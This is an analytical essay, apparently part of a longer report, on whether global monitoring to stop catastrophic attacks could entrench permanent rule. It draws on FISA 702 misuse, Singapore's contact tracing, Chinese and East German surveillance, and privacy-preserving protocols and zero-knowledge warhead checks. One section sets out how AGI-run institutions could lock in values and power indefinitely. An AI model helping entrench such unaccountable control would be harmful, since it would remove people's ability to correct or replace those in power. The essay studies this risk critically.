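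These cases do not show that designers know how to make inspections safe, because there are only a handful of them and governments chose which ones to allow. States joined the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO partly because these bodies would be too weak to threaten them. The bodies' good record may therefore come from their weakness as much as from their rules.

The record is also a poor guide to the inspectorate that an offense-dominant world would need. UNSCOM had nearly unlimited legal access to a country with about a quarter of one percent of today's world population, and it took four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 17 months. Both periods are longer than the 12 months that Baruch thought a state might need to build a bomb after seizing a plant, and a group that could destroy civilization with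 a few months' work would have had plenty of time in either.

None of these bodies could punish a great power for a violation. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer serious cases to the Security Council, but its permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. An inspectorate that could stop every civilization-destroying attack would need much wider access than UNSCOM had and much faster enforcement than the Security Council has ever provided. The Baruch Plan came closest to proposing such a body, but it was never adopted, so nobody knows how that body would have behaved.

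## How surveillance is put to new uses and helps regimes last

No international inspectorate has ever had police powers over ordinary people, so the history of inspections can't show what an operator with such powers would do. National surveillance systems are a better guide. A monitoring system could lead to permanent rule in two steps. First, someone uses it for a purpose it wasn't built for. Then the regime that controls it survives everything that normally brings regimes down. The first step is common and well documented, even in democracies. There is less evidence on the second, because no totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century and the best studies measure protests, arrests and trust rather than how long regimes survive.

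### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than issuing a separate order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Because foreigners also talk to Americans, the agencies collect many Americans' messages too. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant.

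In May 2023 the court unsealed an April 2022 opinion which revealed that the FBI had made about 278,000 improper searches. *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) lists some of the people affected: crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests after police killed George Floyd. One batch search covered 19,000 donors to a losing congressional candidate. (McBrien describes all of these as searches of Section 702 data, but the court's wording covers raw FISA data more generally, so some may not have touched Section 702 material.) The government blamed much of this on staff who misunderstood the rules. That is plausible but not very comforting, because it means that political donors and protesters ended up in searches of foreign intelligence without anyone planning it.

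The FBI then tightened its procedures, and in April 2024 Congress wrote most of the changes into law. Agents must record why they are searching for an American and, with some exceptions, get approval from a supervisor or attorney first. The Justice Department audits the searches. According to the official *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
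|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The same document gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent, which would mean about 80 improper searches in 2025 if it applied to all those made that year. Congress also ordered a review by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, published as *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the reviewers found compliance had improved. But they had looked at only one year and could not say that the problems were "entirely in the past".

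The official counts are also incomplete. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff search for Americans without recording a reason or getting approval. Nobody counted or audited these searches. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, and the department later told the court it had switched the tool off in early 2025. According to press reports of a classified opinion from March 2026, the FBI went on using a similar tool, and the National Security Agency and the CIA had their own. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement and knows the 2026 opinion only from those reports. Still, if the reports are right, the totals for both 2024 and 2025 are minimums. About 112,000 uncounted searches in 2025 would cancel out the reported fall since 2022, and the public cannot know how many there were.

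Congress had given Section 702 an expiry date, a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone discovering abuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the section was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026. Collection has still continued for almost six months, because orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The court reportedly approved a new one-year authorization in March, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show the court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

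The agencies and their allies in Congress want the law back before then. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 data, and in November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the program. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two leading Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were also pushing for renewal before the new Congress met. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

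If Congress does nothing, the agencies may still find another way to collect the same intelligence. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to look for one and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An expiry date gives critics some bargaining power, since supporters have to win a new vote. But it's hard to let a surveillance program end once the government depends on it, and a system that protected civilization from destruction would be much harder to give up.

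### A contact-tracing app in a murder inquiry

Singapore's TraceTogether program shows that a promise about data can fail even when nobody breaks the law. The government launched the COVID-19 contact-tracing app in March 2020 and later offered a wearable version. Both used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. Ministers assured the public that officials would use the data only to trace infections, and by January 2021 nearly four in five residents had joined.

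That month a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already allowed them to demand almost any data, and it made no exception for TraceTogether. The minister who had given the earlier assurance admitted he hadn't been thinking of the code. The police had used the power once for TraceTogether data, in a murder case.

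After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, or both. The law also required the government to stop collecting the data and delete it once it was no longer needed for the pandemic response. In 2023 the government retired the system and said it had deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

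So the new use lasted, but the government seems to have mostly kept to the limits on it. It had a strong reason to accept those limits, because TraceTogether worked only if people kept carrying it, and many could have left their phones at home. People wearing Bostrom's compulsory freedom tags would not have that bargaining power. The tags' recordings would also be used first in the most sympathetic cases. Few people would object to using them to solve a murder, and after that it would be hard to explain why the police should ignore a recording of a rape or a kidnapping.

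### Large systems that have done less harm than expected

Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German. In 2000, he would not have been surprised if told that abuses would be orders of magnitude worse by 2023 than they were. He accepts that abuses happen and does not offer these organizations as models, but he thinks it is worth finding out why they have done so much less damage than the Stasi.

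Part of the answer is probably that companies like Apple can't arrest anyone and have competitors, while American agencies have to deal with courts, elections and journalists. These restraints come from outside the surveillance system, and a single world operator might not face any of them. There may also have been more abuse than the record shows, since a secret agency's abuses are hard to see. Outsiders learned of the FBI's improper searches only because a court disclosed them, more than a year after writing its opinion.

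Two decades of restraint are also weak evidence about rare dangers such as turnkey totalitarianism. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a government willing to turn such a surveillance system against its own people will take power. The system would then have an 80 percent chance of getting through its first 22 years without serious abuse, but the chance of at least one such government over a century would be about 63 percent.

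### Cameras and protest in China

The best-known evidence that surveillance helps an authoritarian government comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest reported between 2014 and 2020. They found that after unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras the following quarter.

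It's harder to tell whether these purchases reduced later protests. A city that buys many cameras may be unusually prone to protest, which would make the cameras look useless, or it may have many police, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which officials don't control but which affect how likely people are to gather in the street. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

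This is good evidence that surveillance helps suppress local protest, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cameras. The weather was random, but officials chose where to put the cameras, and those places may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues did check for some alternatives, such as local wealth. Their count of unrest also depends on news reports, and a government that prevents protests can often prevent reporting too. Most importantly, they did not test whether facial recognition kept the Communist Party in power, since the party was never close to losing power in those years.

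They also found that repression can help the industry that supplies it. In the two years after winning a government facial recognition contract, companies produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. A government that buys tools of control may therefore get better tools later, without having to choose between control and innovation.

In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict COVID-19 rules, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. China's camera network, the world's largest, didn't stop them from gathering, but police later used cameras and phone data to find participants. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, partly because the virus was spreading anyway, but it stayed in power.

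Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a ruler who can't tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for example by paying for public services. If surveillance can identify the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance program that reached different Chinese counties at different times. He used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes in counties that had adopted the program with changes over the same period in those that had not. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. The comparison is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have followed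 similar trends, which may not hold if officials installed the system first where they expected trouble. If Xu is right, surveillance harms the whole population, not only the people the police arrest.

### What the Stasi achieved

East Germany is a useful test because its surveillance was extreme, its archives are open and its government fell anyway. By 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 informers as well as its full-time staff. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied the effects of this spying on people after East Germany ceased to exist.

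Roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of residents informed for the Stasi, depending on the county. The Stasi's district offices had considerable freedom in recruiting, so neighboring counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers of informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared such neighbors, assuming they were otherwise similar, using survey data from after German reunification in 1990. In counties with more spying, people trusted strangers and institutions less, earned less, and were less likely to be self-employed and more exposed to unemployment.

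These effects lasted long after the spying stopped. They suggest that surveillance might help a regime partly by making people too suspicious to organize, but the study can't confirm this because it measured trust only after the regime had ended. It also compared higher and lower levels of spying within one police state, so it can't show how East Germans would have fared with no secret police.

Lack of information wasn't the main reason the Stasi failed to save East Germany. In June 1989 it reported that the country had about 160 opposition groups with around 2,500 active members, and it had placed informers in many of the groups. Yet on October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, most of whom had never belonged to a group that an informer could join. Armed units were ready to stop the march, but local leaders decided not to use them. Soviet troops had rescued the government in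 1953, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it clear that they would not do so again. The Berlin Wall opened a month after the march.

Surveillance can even provoke resistance. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used secret police files from communist Poland. To separate the effect of surveillance from how rebellious a town already was, they used the way the Catholic Church assigned priests, some of whom secretly spied for the police. Communities under heavier surveillance were more likely to protest, although they committed less sabotage. Interviews and archives suggested that the spying made people angry and gave them a reason to show their loyalties openly. The study concerns human spies in a country with an unusually strong church, and cameras may not make people as angry as priests who turn out to be informers.

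In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) built a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to speak against the risk of punishment. An authority adjusts its surveillance and punishments to reduce dissent using as few resources as it can. They proved that for any population, some policy would make everyone censor themselves completely. But if people are willing to endure punishment early on, an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts step by step may take a long time to reach that policy, or never reach it. The model is simplified, and nobody has tested it against real regimes. If the result holds for them, people would have the best chance of limiting a monitoring system in its first years, when it looks least threatening.

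Surveillance tools are changing faster than researchers can evaluate them. *The Party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) describes how Chinese authorities are adding AI to policing, courts and prisons, and to tools for monitoring opinion in minority languages. The institute gets much of its money from Australia's defense department, and its report documents what the authorities are building rather than how well it works. The studies of facial recognition use data that ends in 2020, before governments could use language models to read a whole country's messages. They probably understate what a government could do now, but nobody has measured by how much.

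### Five ways a regime can end

Even very effective repression protects a regime from only some of the dangers it faces. Regimes usually fall because of foreign rivals, popular revolt, splits among the elite, failed successions, or a gradual change in what the rulers believe. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after 12 years. Soviet rule lasted 74 years and ended through a combination of the other four causes.

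Coups by insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures count leaders, and a regime often survives when one general replaces another.

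Regimes usually survive a dictator's natural death. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and finds that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Succession matters more over the long run, because a new leader may have different goals.

A regime that hopes to last forever has to deal with all five dangers, because their risks add up. Suppose each danger has a 0.5 percent chance of ending the regime in any given year. The total risk is then about 2.5 percent a year, and the regime has an even chance of falling within 28 years. If monitoring eliminates three of the dangers, that period grows to about 69 years. Eliminating a fourth extends it to about 140 years, which is still far from permanent. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the total risk has to stay below about 0.07 percent a year.

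### What global monitoring would remove

Of the things that can end a regime, foreign rivals are the easiest for a global system to remove, because once every state has disarmed, no foreign army is left to intervene. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that rivals also matter for reasons other than military intervention. He thinks war ended Nazism, but that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism weakened because the leadership changed. After Stalin and Mao died, the men who eventually replaced them were less willing to kill on the same scale and more interested in prosperity. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and Deng Xiaoping opened China's economy after 1978. Both regimes stayed authoritarian but were no longer totalitarian in the way their founders had intended.

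Caplan argues that free countries speed up this loss of faith. Their wealth embarrasses leaders who promised to overtake them, and totalitarian governments must loosen control to build an economy that can compete. A totalitarian world government would have no rival to keep up with or be compared to. It could stay poor and incompetent for centuries without anyone noticing how much better things might have been. On Caplan's account, removing foreign rivals therefore also slows the drift of values.

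This is why Caplan fears that alarm about climate change, pandemics or advanced AI could lead governments to adopt measures that a totalitarian movement could easily take over, such as widespread surveillance. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours describes this fear in its overview of stable totalitarianism. Caplan's argument rests on a handful of regimes, and history offers some counterexamples. North Korea's rulers know how much richer South Korea is, yet three generations of the Kim family have kept control. Foreign prosperity seems to weaken some governments but not to reliably end them.

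Global monitoring would probably make organized revolt very rare, but it would do less against a sudden crowd like the one in Leipzig. A ruler could also use it to watch generals and ministers, making it harder for them to plan a coup. But whoever runs the monitoring becomes the most dangerous insider. In 1979, the director of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at dinner.

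Monitoring can't stop a ruler from dying or a successor from having second thoughts, but Caplan suggests that other technologies might help with both. Life extension could postpone successions, and genetic or brain tests might identify people likely to be disloyal. There was no reliable version of either when he wrote, and there still isn't.

### How AI could fix values in place

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that technology could deal with the remaining causes. It concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can, would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

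Human institutions drift because people die and each generation understands its instructions a little differently. An institution run by AGI could preserve something much closer to its founders' minds than the written words of a constitution. It could store a digital system that understands the founders' values in detail, make exact copies of it, and consult an original copy whenever the right answer in a new situation was unclear. Before giving power to a newer AI system, it could have older copies check that the new system had the same goals.

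Ordinary error correction would protect the stored copies. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering the same error before the next inspection. If inspectors accept the version most copies share, the error survives only when at least two copies have it, which happens about three times in a million. With eleven copies, at least six would need the error, and the chance falls to about one in two thousand trillion. These figures assume the copies fail independently, but a single hacker or a shared design flaw could corrupt them all.

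Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that outside threats would be unlikely to destroy such an institution if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. Its police and army would be made up of AI workers, which would not age, retire or raise children with new ideas. Succession and drift would therefore no longer be serious dangers, and coups wouldn't be either if every system really was loyal.

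Their argument depends on some large assumptions. Developers would have to know how to give AI systems lasting goals and verify that they had succeeded, which they can't yet do reliably. The founders would also have to agree on what to preserve and want their choice to bind everyone who came after them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that anyone would attempt it. An institution could also use the same methods to preserve a liberal constitution that guarantees free elections, so a stable regime wouldn't necessarily be a tyranny.

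Global monitoring would therefore help make a regime permanent by dealing with foreign rivals and most organized opposition, while AGI would deal with the people inside the regime who might change their minds. A monitoring system with human staff could still support a long dictatorship, but it would have trouble lasting for a thousand years.

### Loyal agents and accurate reports

The main reply to these arguments is that rulers still have to trust staff they can't watch personally. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Greitens (2016) found that dictators therefore face a tradeoff between preventing coups and gathering good intelligence. A dictator who fears a coup divides the security services into rival agencies so that no chief becomes too strong. But rival agencies compete and hoard information, so they understand the population less well, and they tend to use more violence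 because they can't pick out the real opponents. A single, unified agency gathers better intelligence but gives its director a better chance of seizing power.

A system that had to catch nearly every would-be destroyer of civilization would need to share information quickly, so its designers would be under pressure to unify it. A unified system would leave the ruler more exposed to a coup by whoever ran it. This makes lasting rule by one person less likely, but it does little to protect everyone else, since a system director who seized power would still control the monitoring. If AI replaced most of the staff, the ruler would have fewer people to fear, but someone would still have to control the AI.

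Rulers also need accurate information. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less reason they have to tell him the truth, a problem he calls the dictator's dilemma. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced a 1958 grain crop nearly twice its true size. It went on taking grain from villages that had too little, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

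Better sensors would solve part of this problem. Satellite images can give an estimate of the size of a wheat crop without relying on a frightened official's report, and payment records can show whether a factory is really selling anything. It is much harder to learn what people would do if they stopped being afraid, because a microphone records only what they say, which in a police state may differ greatly from what they think. *Now Out of Never* (Kuran 1991) argues that the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise because people had hidden their real opinions from one another as well as from the police. Once a few people revealed their opinions, others discovered that they were not alone.

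AI doesn't automatically solve this problem. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang studied AI systems trained to recognize content that Chinese censors would remove. The systems learn from what people write, and people who fear punishment write less of what they think. Yang found that heavier censorship and repression made the systems less accurate. They were least accurate in a crisis, when people suddenly spoke more openly and the government most needed to understand them. Adding more data of the same kind didn't easily fix this.

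Yang found that data from the free world did help, where people say openly what citizens of a dictatorship keep to themselves. A government that ruled the whole planet would have no free countries to collect data from. It could use records from before it took power, but these would become less useful as language changed and people found new grievances. Although a global regime would be safe from foreign armies, it might understand its subjects less well than China's government does today.

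## Systems that limit what the watcher learns

Monitoring systems usually give their operators far more information than the task requires. UN inspectors in Iraq carried radio scanners that picked up details of how the country guarded its president, and police used Singapore's contact-tracing records in a murder case. Some researchers think better design could remove most of this extra information. A common example is the bomb-sniffing dog. An officer who opens a bag to look for explosives also sees the owner's letters and medicines. If a reliable dog sniffs the bag and doesn't react, the officer learns only that it holds no bomb.

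Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this goal structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and how they may use that knowledge. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested the name, but the idea is ancient. A secret ballot, for example, lets officials count the votes without learning how anyone voted.

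### Five parts and three problems

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

- Input privacy lets people process information without seeing it. An envelope lets the postal service carry a letter without reading it.
- Output privacy stops the recipient from working backward from a result to other facts about the people behind it. A letter writer achieves this by leaving out sensitive details.
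- Input verification shows that information came from the right source, as a signature does.
- Output verification shows that the processing went as agreed. An unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the letter.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. The letter might travel in a safe that only the recipient can open.

A monitoring system would need all five. Suppose software watches everyone's camera feed and reports only bomb-making. This would give people some input privacy, but they would also want to know that the feeds were genuine, that the approved software was running, and that nobody could secretly add a search for protesters.

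Without modern cryptography, three problems make it hard to limit what a watcher learns. The copy problem is that once someone has a copy of information, no technical barrier stops them from using it for something else. The bundling problem is that one fact usually comes with others. A driver's license shows a bartender the customer's address as well as their age, and the bartender would have no way to verify a birth date cut out of the card. A trusted third party could look at the whole card and report only the age, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because someone would then have to watch the third party, who now knows more than anyone else.

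Cryptography helps most with the bundling and oversight problems. A digital credential can prove that its holder is over 21 without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate an answer from their combined data without showing the data to one another, so no third party has to see everything. But Trask and colleagues accept that nothing can fully solve the copy problem, because whoever receives the answer can keep it.

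### Finding a bank robber among 150,000 phones

The ACLU's *Cell Tower Dumps* describes the FBI's 2010 hunt for a pair of bank robbers known as the "High Country Bandits". The FBI had little useful security footage, so it asked phone companies for records of every phone near the robbed banks at the relevant times. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that the records covered about 150,000 users and that only one phone had been near all three banks at the right times. The FBI arrested its owner and proved that he was one of the robbers. But the FBI had also collected the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders, and no established procedure let outsiders check what it did with them.

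The same three researchers had already designed a way to find the robber without exposing the bystanders, and tested it on a small scale in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014). It needs several government agencies, here called A, B and C, perhaps one from each branch of government. Each agency holds a private key. A repository stores the phone records with every number encrypted under all three agencies' public keys, so no agency can read the records alone.

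The method uses two kinds of encryption. ElGamal encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so the same phone number looks different in every record and nobody can match them. Pohlig-Hellman encryption, under a given set of keys, always turns the same number into the same code, so matches become visible. The agencies convert the records from ElGamal to Pohlig-Hellman without ever exposing the numbers:

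1. The agencies agree which sets of records to compare, and each creates a temporary Pohlig-Hellman key.
2. Agency A removes its own ElGamal layer from every record and adds a layer with its temporary key. The layers belonging to B and C still hide the phone numbers.
3. B does the same, and then C. Every record now has three temporary layers and no ElGamal layers.
4. The agencies compare the codes. A phone that was near all three banks has the same code in all three sets.
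5. If only a few codes match, the agencies remove their temporary layers from those records alone and read the numbers. If far too many match, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read them.

This works because the order of the layers doesn't matter. Pohlig-Hellman encryption raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. For example, if the number is 5, the prime is 23, and the secret powers are 3 and 5, raising 5 to the power 3 gives a remainder of 10, and raising 10 to the power 5 gives 19. In the opposite order, the remainders are 20 and then 19 again. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long. An ElGamal ciphertext is a pair, (*g*ʳ, *m* × *h*ʳ), where *m* is the phone number, *g* is a fixed public number, *h* is the public key and *r* is random. Raising both halves to a power *e* gives a valid ElGamal encryption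 of *m*ᵉ, so an agency can add its temporary layer while other agencies' ElGamal layers are still on.

At the end of the search, the agencies know the matching phone numbers, the size of each set and how much the sets overlap. The original program took 116 minutes to process 150,000 records on three computers, and the 2016 version took 10.5 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, the same setup would take about 13 months to process one record for every person on Earth. A thousand times as much hardware could do it in about 10 hours, so computing power is not a serious obstacle to this kind of search.

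Segal and colleagues also designed a private way to trace a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, a search that extends three calls from one suspect covers about 27,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. Their program gathered a set of that size in under two minutes while keeping every number encrypted, and the agencies could then compare it with other sets. Each warrant names a target, limits how many calls away the search may go, and stops it from passing through very popular numbers, such as a pizza restaurant's, because otherwise everyone who had called the restaurant would look like the suspect's associate.

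The privacy guarantee holds only if the agencies follow the procedure, at least one of them refuses to conspire with the others, and the phone companies don't secretly help any agency. A ruler who controlled all the agencies would have everyone's records and every key needed to read them.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

A safer approach is never to record the sensitive information. Disarmament inspectors need to know that an object is a real warhead, because a country that handed over dummies could keep its weapons. But a measurement detailed enough to prove that a warhead is real would normally reveal its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain why such devices are hard to accept in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge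 Protocol*. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it, and complicated electronics make both harder to check.

They propose a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the totals match, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags were equal, but he can't tell how many marbles came from the bags. If Alice rigs one pair, there is a one in ten chance that Bob doesn't pick it. Three rounds cut her chance of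 cheating successfully to one in a thousand.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) shows in simulations that the same idea could work with neutrons, and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a simple version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. Before the inspection, the host secretly "preloads" each detector with bubbles by exposing it to neutrons. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 bubbles, and a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 700 at a certain spot. The host preloads the detector there with 500. After the test, every detector should show about 1,200, with the same random variation as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector can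 count the bubbles herself, because a uniform image contains no information about the design.

The host could still try to pass off a dummy by preparing a preload that matches it. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which detectors go with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead she already trusts. With ten objects, and a test that misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheating host would have at most a 19 percent chance of escaping detection. Three independent tests would reduce that to less than 1 percent. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch produces an image that is no longer flat.

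The experiment used two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel instead of a warhead. An identical arrangement of cubes gave the expected flat result. The test clearly detected when the arrangement was swapped from left to right, when a steel cube was added and when one was removed. Replacing one steel cube with aluminum showed up less clearly. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time, so the researchers recommended repeated tests or a stricter standard for changes that small. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* demonstrates another method, in which the host puts a secret filter in the beam and inspectors measure only the combination of filter and object.

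A panel that reviewed the protocol at Sandia National Laboratories found a large gap, because the test shows only that objects are the same (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). Ten identical objects could be ten empty containers unless inspectors have some other way of knowing that one is a warhead. Taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile would help, but inspectors would then have to guard it continuously. The panel also worried that small positioning errors could leak information. It liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which could strengthen other kinds of inspection too.

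Zero-knowledge inspection hides a warhead's design from inspectors but not its location. It also can't find warheads the host country hasn't declared. Its main advantage is that a later government can't unlock the design data, because nobody recorded them.

### Limits on what investigators can ask

Monitoring people usually means recording something. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler describes controls for information that already exists. A query budget caps the number of questions investigators may ask, so they can't work through the whole population. Filters block certain kinds of questions. Time windows open records only while a threat is active, or delay their release until they are useful only for checking what officials did. Software can remove names from results and restore them only with permission, perhaps from several key holders.

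Drexler sketches a domestic security system that combines these controls. AI systems inside a secure boundary search rich data for signs of planned hijackings, bombings or biological attacks, but they can report only specific evidence of a threat. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Strong evidence gives them access to more information, much as a subpoena does. He notes that similar limits have worked between enemies, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, but only so often and under set conditions.

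A query budget is a good defense against mass surveillance but a poor one against targeted repression. If a country of 16 million people, about the size of East Germany, allowed its police ten searches a day, they could look up only 0.02 percent of the population in a year. But those 3,650 searches would be more than enough to cover the roughly 2,500 active opposition members whom the Stasi counted in 1989. A few questions can also reveal a lot. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions, each ruling out half the remaining people, would be enough to single out one person among 8.2 billion.

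Differential privacy gives a much firmer guarantee by adding random noise to results. One person's data can raise or lower the probability of any result by no more than a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This works well for a census, which needs totals, but is nearly useless for finding a lone attacker, because the result has to change when that one person appears. With ε = 1 and one false alarm per 10,000 tests, an attacker's presence could raise the chance of an alarm to at most 2.7 in 10,000. Some researchers have designed versions that protect only people who aren't targets, which requires someone to decide who the targets are.

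Garfinkel (2018) argues more broadly that, although privacy and security often conflict, better technology can make the conflict much smaller. Software can examine data first, so that people see only what it flags. Auditors can read its source code, measure how often it is wrong and keep a reliable log of what it did, all of which is much harder with thousands of human analysts. Software is also less likely to commit some human abuses, such as National Security Agency staff looking up lovers and exes, which happened often enough that staff called it LOVEINT.

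The false alarm rate assumed earlier for the High-tech Panopticon supports Garfinkel's argument. At that rate, strangers would watch the average person for about half an hour in a lifetime, which is probably less intrusive than most people expect when they hear about compulsory cameras. But the operator could set the software to flag more activity without the people wearing the cameras noticing, whereas a traveler can see the dog and hear whether it barks.

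Zero-knowledge proofs may be part of the answer. In a technique that Garfinkel credits to Joshua Kroll, an agency would use them to show the public that it was still following an approved procedure, without publishing details that criminals could exploit. The proofs would reveal a secret change to the approved software, but not a second, unapproved program reading the same cameras.

Nielsen hopes to go further with "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. He uses "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which protects the world only if everyone who builds powerful AI chooses to make it safe.

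Nielsen says that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition and have rarely shared work among people with different motives, because their designers put the regime first. He finds this encouraging, since he thinks it leaves obvious improvements that nobody has tried. He contrasts these systems with the messaging app Signal, which tries to put its users first. However, he says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make competition hard to use as a safeguard. He has set a goal but has not yet proposed a system that meets it.

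### AI inspectors that forget

Some inspections require expert judgment, such as deciding whether a laboratory's notebooks describe a vaccine or a weapon. A human expert who read the notebooks would also remember other things in them. An AI model could read them and give a one-word answer, and its operators could then erase all the data it had processed.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes the conditions for this. The model must keep no memory between tasks, its inputs and outputs must be strictly limited, and all parties must trust it and consider it capable of the work. Two rival states could then agree on a question, supply their secret data and receive the same answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using such a system to check complicated facts about a rival's AI models, but says this would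 need favorable developments in AI technology.

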